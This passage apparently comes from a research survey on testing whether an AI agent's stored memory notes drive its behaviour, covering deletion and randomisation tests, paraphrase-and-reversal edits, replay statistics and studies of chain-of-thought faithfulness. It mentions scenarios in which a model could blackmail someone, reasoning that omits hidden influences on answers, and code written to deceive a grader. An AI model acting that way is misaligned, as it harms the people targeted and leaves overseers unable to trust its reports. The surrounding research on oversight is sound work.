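The stability rule rejects an entry only if the altered version works better than the original, so it does not check that the entry keeps its benefit when altered, as Srivastava says it does. Suppose the model scores 0 without memory, 1 with an entry and 0 with the altered entry. The alteration has removed the whole benefit, but the stability is 1 − 0 = 1, so the entry passes. To test whether the benefit survives, the method should compare the altered entry with no memory. The expected result also depends on the alteration,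 because the benefit should survive a paraphrase but not a changed fact.

An add-one test is also likely to miss entries that work only together, but this benchmark has too few suitable questions to show the problem. It has 89 useful entries for 87 questions, and its measures require at least one per question, so at most two questions have more than one. At least 23 of the 25 questions that originally needed several pieces of evidence must therefore have a single entry that combines them.

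Behnam and Wang also object that the method needs the correct answer to select the entries, and a deployed agent doesn't have that answer. An investigator who already knows what went wrong does, so the add-one comparison suits an investigation better than everyday retrieval.

### Questions that depend on one entry

Redundancy is less of a problem if the investigator can write the test question. In *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to manage an agent's memory, and use deletions to decide which entries to reward. They generate a question about one turn of a conversation and keep it only if the model can't answer it from general knowledge, the chosen turn supports the answer, and the other turns don't. Without the chosen turn, the model got 98.7% of these questions wrong, compared with 5.2% of ordinary questions about the same kind of conversation.

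This large effect lets one deletion replace many repeated tests. For ordinary questions, Jia and colleagues estimate that deleting an entry changes the result by only 3.9 percentage points, because several turns often contain the same evidence. With a judging error of 5%, detecting this 95% of the time takes about

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.039² ≈ 340

tests for each entry.

The checks apply to the original conversation, while the deletions apply to entries the agent wrote from it. The agent can write the same fact into several entries, which weakens the guarantee. During training, deleting the entry the model cited made a correct answer wrong in 68% of cases. Jia and colleagues attribute most of the other 32% to duplicates or near-duplicates. They therefore give a cited entry partial credit (0.6 out of 1) when deleting it changes nothing. An entry receives full credit if deleting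 it makes a correct answer wrong, and −1 if deleting it corrects a wrong answer.

Checking the logs made many deletions unnecessary. About 74.6% of entries never appeared in anything the model read, and deleting all of them changed accuracy by 0.1 points. The researchers compared 500 pairs of runs and found that the model received identical text before and after the deletion, so the small difference came from the judge. Deleting the 7.2% of entries that the model had cited lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. In a calibration test, every entry whose deletion changed an answer had been cited, but only 65% of the cited entries had this effect. Citations were therefore useful here for choosing which entries to test, but the researchers still had to delete those entries to find out which ones changed an answer. The test involved short answers to questions, where a model can cite its sources more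 easily than in a long task with many actions.

The deletion results also improved training. On 975 questions from five conversations, the trained model reached 70.2% accuracy with rewards based only on retrieval and citation, and 77.5% when the rewards also used the deletion results. When the researchers assigned those results to random entries, accuracy was 70.5%. The improvement must therefore have come from matching the results to the correct entries, not from a change in the size or number of rewards.

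### Randomising what the agent receives

The deletion tests in *Hindsight Memory-PRM* apply only to entries the agent has retrieved. Behnam and Wang's Causal Memory Policy also covers entries that ordinary retrieval would leave out, by filling a few places in the input with randomly chosen entries. They found that retrieval never selected 54% of the entries needed to answer questions in LongMemEval and 67% of those in LoCoMo, so deleting those entries from the store would not show their value.

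The method spreads the random places evenly over a pool of candidate entries. In one example, 90 runs with two random places each provide 180 places for 32 entries, so each entry appears five or six times. The estimated effect of an entry is then

(average outcome in runs with the entry) − (average outcome in runs without it)

Entries are assigned to runs at random, so difficult questions don't bias the comparison as they do in ordinary logs. Choosing each entry independently would give the same average number of appearances but leave about a third of the pool with fewer than five. Even with a balanced design, the estimates are rough. If half of all runs succeed, the estimate for an entry that appears five or six times has a standard error of about 22 percentage points.

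Random places also work poorly for entries that the agent needs together. In Behnam and Wang's data, the model's accuracy stayed near 20% when it had only some of the required entries and rose to 73% when it had them all. Questions with complete evidence may have been easier in other ways, but the jump suggests that many entries are of little use alone. A random place shows the value of such an entry only in runs where the others are also present.

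An entry's effect also depends heavily on the question. On LoCoMo, most required entries mattered for only one question in 30. When Behnam and Wang estimated an entry's effect separately for each question, the score for distinguishing required from unneeded entries was 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Averaging the effects over all questions lowered the score to 0.58. None of the averages they tried predicted well how useful an entry would be for new questions. The method can therefore help explain a particular answer, but they do not claim that it can be used to decide which entries to keep.

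They also made sure that the pool contained the required entries. When they tried three practical rules for choosing the pool without knowing which entries were required, the rules found almost none of them. An investigator with a specific incident has an easier task, because the possible causes are usually the entries in the log and a few others on the same subject.

Behnam's LEDGER identifies which entries' values can be determined from a log. If retrieval always selects two entries together, at most their combined value can be determined, so LEDGER treats them as one unit until retrieval separates them. Varying the number of delivered entries isn't enough on its own. When Behnam used sets of three, five and eight from a fixed ranking, he could determine the values of only 0.1% of entries from the log, because each larger set contained all of the smaller ones.

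LEDGER also reserves part of each set for relevant entries that retrieval has rarely selected. On a collection of HotpotQA questions, this raised the determined share to 79.7% but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. On LoCoMo, where ordinary retrieval often missed the evidence, accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Estimating interactions between all pairs as well would require a log with sets of at least three different sizes and many more combinations of entries.

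### From an entry to the operation behind it

Finding the responsible entry doesn't explain how it came to be wrong. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) records every operation that creates, changes or retrieves a memory, and connects them in a graph. A language model then follows the information through the graph to look for the earliest faulty operation that was decisive for the failure.

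Deng and colleagues call an operation decisive if correcting its output would have led to the right answer, assuming every later step worked perfectly. They use this counterfactual only as a definition and do not replay the corrected history, because that would take a lot of computation and a later step could fail for a different reason.

On 160 failures that people had labelled, the best method with GPT-5.4 searched a list of operations without using the connections between them, and it identified the faulty operation in 46% of cases. Following the graph gave 38%, and reading the log in one pass gave 19%. A tool with this accuracy can suggest where to look, but an investigator should confirm the result with a replay. If a weekly rewrite seems to have removed `--serial` from the shop's note, the investigator can restore the flag in the rewritten note and run the discount task again.

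## What a change, or no change, in behaviour shows

If the shop's agent stops typing `--serial` when a developer deletes the note and starts again when the developer restores it, far more consistently than chance would allow, then the agent depended on the note for that task. The developer would need further tests to show that the agent interprets the note as the developer does, that it needs the note for other tasks, or that no other stored text affects the command.

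Stored text that affects behaviour can make it worse. One of the note-keeping agents in *Is this machine playing?* had wrongly recorded that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Erasing this belief significantly raised its score for building a tall tower. Another agent had learned to throw blocks in mid-jump. Without its notes on this technique, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the island's highest point. But when the goal was to get more objects there, it did better without the notes, probably because it went back to a slower, more reliable method. The same edit can look harmful or helpful depending on the task.

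### Pairing a paraphrase with a reversal

A developer reads the `--serial` note as advice about tests that share a database, but the agent might be responding to the advice, to the string `--serial`, or to the note's length. A paraphrase keeps the advice, while a reversal changes it. Each edit may or may not change the agent's behaviour compared with the original note, so testing both gives four possible results.

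| Paraphrase | Reversal | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Change | The agent responds to the advice, as a human reader would |
| Change | Change | The agent responds to wording or to any disturbance, or the paraphrase altered the advice |
| Change | No change | The agent responds to particular words that the reversal kept and the paraphrase dropped |
| No change | No change | The agent doesn't need the note, doesn't use it, or responds to a word that both edits kept |

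The results support the ordinary reading only if reversing the note changes the agent's behaviour and paraphrasing it does not. The behaviour should also change in the direction the reversed note advises. If that note recommends running the tests in parallel and the agent stops testing altogether, it has reacted to the note without following it. A fuller test also keeps the original note but changes the repository so that every test has its own database, since a human reader would then drop the flag.

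Reversals such as "do not use `--serial`" are risky because they still mention the flag. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured how often language models produce a forbidden word, using 2,500 prompts and 40,000 answers. In 27% of the cases where the model used the forbidden word, the instruction had made that word more likely. A positive instruction that leaves out the flag, such as "run the tests in parallel with eight workers", is a better reversal.

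A paraphrase tests the effect of wording only if it keeps the meaning and changes the wording enough. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, had a language model rewrite 285 prompts and kept the 262 that passed checks for meaning, task constraints, natural English and substantial change in wording. Without the last check, unchanged behaviour after a one-word edit could be taken as evidence that wording doesn't matter.

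One paraphrase is rarely enough, and using several paraphrases and several reversals makes it less likely that one odd phrase decides the result. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* tested five wordings of the criterion that told agents which record to check. Adding the record's identifier cancelled the effect of four of the wordings on Claude Opus 5 and of all five on Claude Fable 5.1. An investigator who had tried only one wording on Opus 5 could have concluded either that the identifier cancels the effect or that it does not.

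### What no change leaves open

If an edit doesn't change behaviour, at least five explanations are possible:

- The agent never received the note, so editing it could have no effect.
- Another entry, a file or the model's weights supplied the same information.
- The edit was too weak, for example because it left the flag in place.
- There were too few runs to detect a change.
- The agent received the note and did not use it.

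An investigator has to rule out other explanations for unchanged behaviour before concluding that the agent did not use the note. The model's recorded input shows whether the note arrived, and replacing the real flag with an invented one exposes most other sources of the flag. To check whether the edit was too weak or the sample too small, the investigator can run a positive control. This puts a different note in the same position, one that should change the command if the agent reads it at all, and uses the same number of replays. If this note has no visible effect either, the experiment could not have detected the influence of the original.

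A report should also separate small effects from uncertain ones, as an equivalence test does. *Plan Pointers* classifies each comparison as within a preset margin, beyond it, or unresolved. When it repeated an earlier study with 80 runs per condition, 15 of 30 comparisons were within the margin, 15 were unresolved, and none was beyond it. If it had listed only the comparisons beyond the margin, readers would not have known that half of the 30 were unresolved.

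Another pair of studies in the same paper shows that more data can change whether an almost identical effect meets a preregistered criterion. Both studies measured how much a defensive add-on to Llama 3.1 8B reduced the difference between two forms of instruction. On 36 families of generated scenarios, the reduction was 17.5 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 26.7), which did not meet the criterion. On 337 families, it was 16.6 points (13.8 to 19.4), which did. The paper says that the earlier result was not a finding of no change.

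### Rare triggers

If the researchers who erased an island agent's notes on making blocks had tested only the three goals on which its performance didn't drop, they would have found no sign that the notes mattered. Many stored notes apply to even fewer tasks. Suppose the shop's agent has a note not to apply discounts to gift cards, and gift cards come up in one task out of 5,000. A random sample of 300 tasks has a 94% chance of including no gift card tasks.

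The number of replays limits what a clean result can establish. If an edit changes behaviour in a share p of situations, the chance that n independent replays show no change is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an edit to the agent's memory changes its behaviour in 1% of replays, the chance of seeing no change in 300 replays is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if 300 replays show no change, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. Thirty replays give a limit of about 10%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%. A rate of 1% can still matter, because an agent that handles 2,000 orders a week would behave differently on about 20 of them.

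The calculation assumes that the replays are independent draws from the situations the agent will face. Running 30 tasks ten times each produces 300 replays but only 30 situations, so the upper limit on the share of tasks the note affects is still about 10%. If the sample includes only ordinary discounts, more replays won't show whether the note affects how the agent handles gift cards.

The investigator also needs an outcome that does not occur by chance. Two unedited runs of an agent often differ, so 300 comparisons of whole runs would almost never show zero changes. The upper limit on a rate when no cases are observed suits a specific event, such as the agent typing an invented flag that appears only in the edited note. It also applies to checks of the edits themselves. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, the researchers read 50 paraphrases and found none that changed the meaning,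 which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 6%.

When a note states the condition under which it applies, testing it on tasks that meet that condition is more efficient than testing it on random tasks. Ten tasks involving gift cards reveal more about a note about gift cards than thousands of random ones. This doesn't help when the note doesn't state the condition, as when a harmless-looking entry affects behaviour only in combination with another.

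### Whether the notes contain everything that matters

A supervisor who reads an agent's notes wants to know whether anything else drives the agent's behaviour, and showing that a note affects that behaviour doesn't answer this. The agent may need the `--serial` note to run the right command, while its choice of which bugs to fix depends on its weights, its instructions or old conversations that the supervisor never sees.

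Clearing the whole store measures the notes' combined effect. *Is this machine playing?* compared the 13 experienced agents with 13 others that had the same model and weights but whose memory files contained only the initial template. When asked to build as many five-block towers as possible, 8 of the experienced agents built more than two, compared with 2 of the others. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, while the others averaged 3.5. The groups did about equally well at building the tallest single tower, though two experienced agents did worse than every agent without experience.

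That experiment reset the model's context and the island every hour, so the agents' files were almost the only place where what they had learned could persist. Most deployed agents also leave traces in their files and message histories, and clearing their notes does not remove those traces.

Swapping memory stores between two agents shows how much of the difference in their behaviour transfers with the notes. Suppose two coding agents use different models, and an investigator counts how often each runs the tests before reporting that it has finished.

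| | With store A | With store B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 90% | 60% |
| **Agent B** | 70% | 40% |

Changing the store changes the rate by 30 points, and changing the agent changes it by 20. If the notes contained everything that distinguishes the two agents, both would score the same with the same store. A supervisor who read only the notes would miss the 20 points that come from the agent. This comparison works only if everything else stays the same, and *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) requires the rest of the system to match for any causal claim about how an agent handles memory.

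*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports memory swaps between pairs of agents in simulated societies. In each pair, an agent from an authoritarian world exchanged memory stores with another agent, while both kept their own personas, the characters assigned to them. Across 20 pairs, neither memory nor persona dominated the agents' answers to a set of questions, although memory had a slightly larger effect. All 20 pairs included the same authoritarian agent, so the balance could be different with another. A further test inside a running world moved the memory store together with the conversation history, so it cannot show what the store alone contributed.

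Records of earlier work can also pass on habits from one model to another. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), one model took over a series of sessions that another had started. On a web-shopping task, Qwen3.5-27B scored about 50 points higher than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Inheriting the larger model's history raised the smaller model's score by about 35 points, closing much of the gap. Inheriting the smaller model's history made the larger one mention budgets and verify its work less, almost as little as the smaller model did. Part of a performance gain could come from inheriting correct work, but stronger models' histories generally still helped among runs with the same outcomes in every earlier session.

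If an agent does poorly after its model is replaced, the new model may read the stored notes differently, or the notes may have been poor to begin with. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) separates these possibilities by comparing how the new model does with the old model's notes and with notes it wrote itself. Only the writer of the notes changes, so the comparison isolates the writer's effect.

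### Edits to a model's written reasoning

Researchers have debated the same inferences for longer in work on chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Like stored memory, this reasoning is text that the model can read and that may or may not determine what it does next. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, added mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with dots. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, four of which are shown in the table. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over edits at different points in the reasoning.

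| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Changed by cutting it short | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing texts) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but hardly raised accuracy. Stored lessons could likewise change an agent's behaviour without changing its success rate. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no improvement over having none, and paraphrasing it left accuracy about the same. Together with the effect of mistakes, this supports the ordinary reading for algebra, that the answers depend on what the reasoning says. However, Lanham and colleagues used different measures for the two edits: accuracy after paraphrasing, and how often answers changed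 after inserting mistakes. They also estimate that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible, so up to a fifth may not have been.

On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the larger model could often answer without the reasoning. If the same applies to memory, a note that affects one model's behaviour may have no effect on its more capable successor.

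In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. When they changed numbers in the step, Gemma-2-9B-IT reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. The model could also make more errors on harder problems without any edit, so continuations from the unedited step are needed as a baseline. Wrong continuations repeated more of the inserted text than correct ones did, which is partial evidence that the edits caused the errors.

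When the model still got the right answer after a step was changed, it was unclear whether it had overlooked the change or noticed and corrected it. Jia and Mu had a language model classify 15,336 such continuations under four sets of instructions. Depending on the instructions, it classed between 4% and 89% of them as silently ignoring the edit. Investigators who use a model to decide whether an agent overlooked a note or rejected it could face the same problem.

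### Whether such edits measure faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent way to observe that process. Their edits can show that the answer depends on the written reasoning, but that reasoning might still leave out an important cause. Jia and Mu therefore call reasoning "load-bearing" if changing it changes what follows, without claiming that it reflects the model's internal computation.

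Another common test puts a hint in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, the test classes its reasoning as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. On three small models, the test classed at least 80% of cases as unfaithful. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases, and in up to 60% for one model. Where the answer changed, the model had therefore used its reasoning, even though that reasoning never mentioned the hint.

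The researchers also generated many explanations for each question. For gemma-3-4b-it, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor's hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that many omissions are due to compression. The result is less reassuring for someone who reads only one explanation, because 90% over 16 attempts is possible even if each explanation has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. Generating more explanations barely helped when hints were hidden in formatting or metadata.

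The dispute is partly about what people want from an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava show that text can be causally important without being complete, and this also applies to an agent's notes. A supervisor may need only the text that drives a behaviour to correct it, but needs a complete account to rule out hidden influences. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. This gives some reason to trust notes more on tasks the agent cannot do without them.

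Other tests compare the text with what happens inside the model. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) replaced the internal activity produced by the reasoning with activity from a run without reasoning. In small pilot experiments, answers often depended only weakly on the reasoning, especially in question answering. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) designed each edit to lead to one known answer. A switch to that answer is better evidence than a general loss of accuracy, for the same reason that an agent typing an invented flag is better evidence than an agent failing its task.

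Deleting a note may also fail to remove its influence if the agent has already written a plan with the note in view. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took reasoning that a model wrote after seeing a hint but that never mentioned it. They copied the beginning of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the effect usually built up gradually.

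### CHIVE: testing explanations by prediction

If the agent uses `--serial` because of its note, then replacing the flag in the note should change the command. An explanation that makes no correct prediction of this kind is of little use, however convincing it sounds. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a study published by Anthropic in August, use this principle to evaluate explanations of unexpected model behaviour. Their automated system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

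1. It collects 30 responses from a model to each prompt.
2. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses.
3. An investigating agent tests possible causes with 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge assesses how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a model made a coding mistake that the investigating agent traced to misleading parameter names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues use the measured results of the edits as ground truth rather than CHIVE's written explanations, because a language model wrote the explanations and they may be partly wrong.

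They then asked another agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions, the agent could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions over reading the transcript alone. This held across two target models, three families of predicting models and many attempts to get more out of the tools. The tools' output usually included the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were both already visible in the transcript, but almost never the causal link between them.

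Activation-reading tools may still be useful despite this result. Most of the behaviours were simple, and the tools may help more with sophisticated ones, such as writing code to deceive a grader. Some measured outcomes are also noisy. With 30 responses per version, the standard error of a difference can reach 13 percentage points, and wrongly labelled outcomes would make a small benefit from the tools harder to detect. But the study gives investigators who can rerun an agent a strong reason to test a note's influence by editing it, and to treat the tools' output as suggestions for which notes to edit.

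Two Qwen models learned from CHIVE's results to judge whether a proposed edit would change their behaviour. They also got better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, although their training included no such hints. A model trained this way might be able to rank stored notes for replay, but Karvonen and colleagues tested edits to prompts, not to the memory of agents that act over many sessions.

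### Unnatural edits and edits that models notice

An edit can create an input that the agent would never encounter in ordinary use. The agent may then ignore the strange text, which makes it look as if it doesn't use the memory, or become cautious, which looks like an effect of the missing advice. Macar and colleagues found evidence that unnatural edits can make an influence look smaller than it is. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose private information, they inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into its reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts had little effect on the final decision. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

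The handwritten sentences and the model's own may have differed in content as well as naturalness, since a sentence written for its context can be more specific. Their immediate effects were also more alike than their final ones. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the model's plan in 65% of cases, and sentences the model wrote did so in 67%.

An investigator can apply the method to memory by having the agent write the alternative note. For the shop, the investigator would rerun the first session in a copy of the repository where every test has its own database, then give the resulting note to the agent in the later task. The note will be in the agent's usual style, but it may differ from the original in more than one fact, so it works best alongside a minimal edit.

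Models can sometimes detect that someone has altered their text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' own answers, reasoning or earlier messages. The insertions argued against preferences the models had consistently expressed, such as indie games over blockbusters. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the altered text as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was inserted, and never identified its own text as foreign. Under the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of changes to its reasoning.

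When models continued altered conversations without being asked about the changes, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on them, and they seldom did. Models also often returned to their original preference without identifying the text as foreign, so silence doesn't show that an edit worked as intended. Style mismatches mainly affected detection, and preference mismatches mainly affected whether the model returned to its usual answer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) also studies prompted detection, with instructions that give a 50% chance that researchers wrote the start of the response.

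These experiments altered text that the models had supposedly written in the current conversation. An agent that reads a memory store often receives text from users, documents or other models, so an unfamiliar style should seem less suspicious. The detection rates may therefore not apply to memory edits, and they are not evidence that agents fail to notice such edits.

Jia and Mu defend unnatural edits by arguing that deployed models regularly receive errors they did not write, for example in tool results, retrieved documents and the work of other agents. This is a good argument when testing how an agent responds to a corrupted memory, but a weaker one when testing how much the agent normally relies on a correct memory. An agent may reject an obvious error and still follow the original entry closely.

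An investigator can control for the strangeness of an edit by also testing a placebo edit that is equally unnatural but concerns an unrelated detail. If only the change to the `--serial` advice affects the test command, strangeness alone is an unlikely explanation. After the run, the investigator can ask a separate copy of the agent whether anyone altered its notes, and ask the same about unedited notes to measure false alarms. Asking beforehand would affect the experiment. Wang and colleagues found that warnings made models more likely to resist altered text and to suspect unaltered text. The investigator can also check the exact input for formatting errors. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the software had inserted hidden tags into another model's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the messages were not its own, and removing the tags substantially changed how often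 it disowned the messages.
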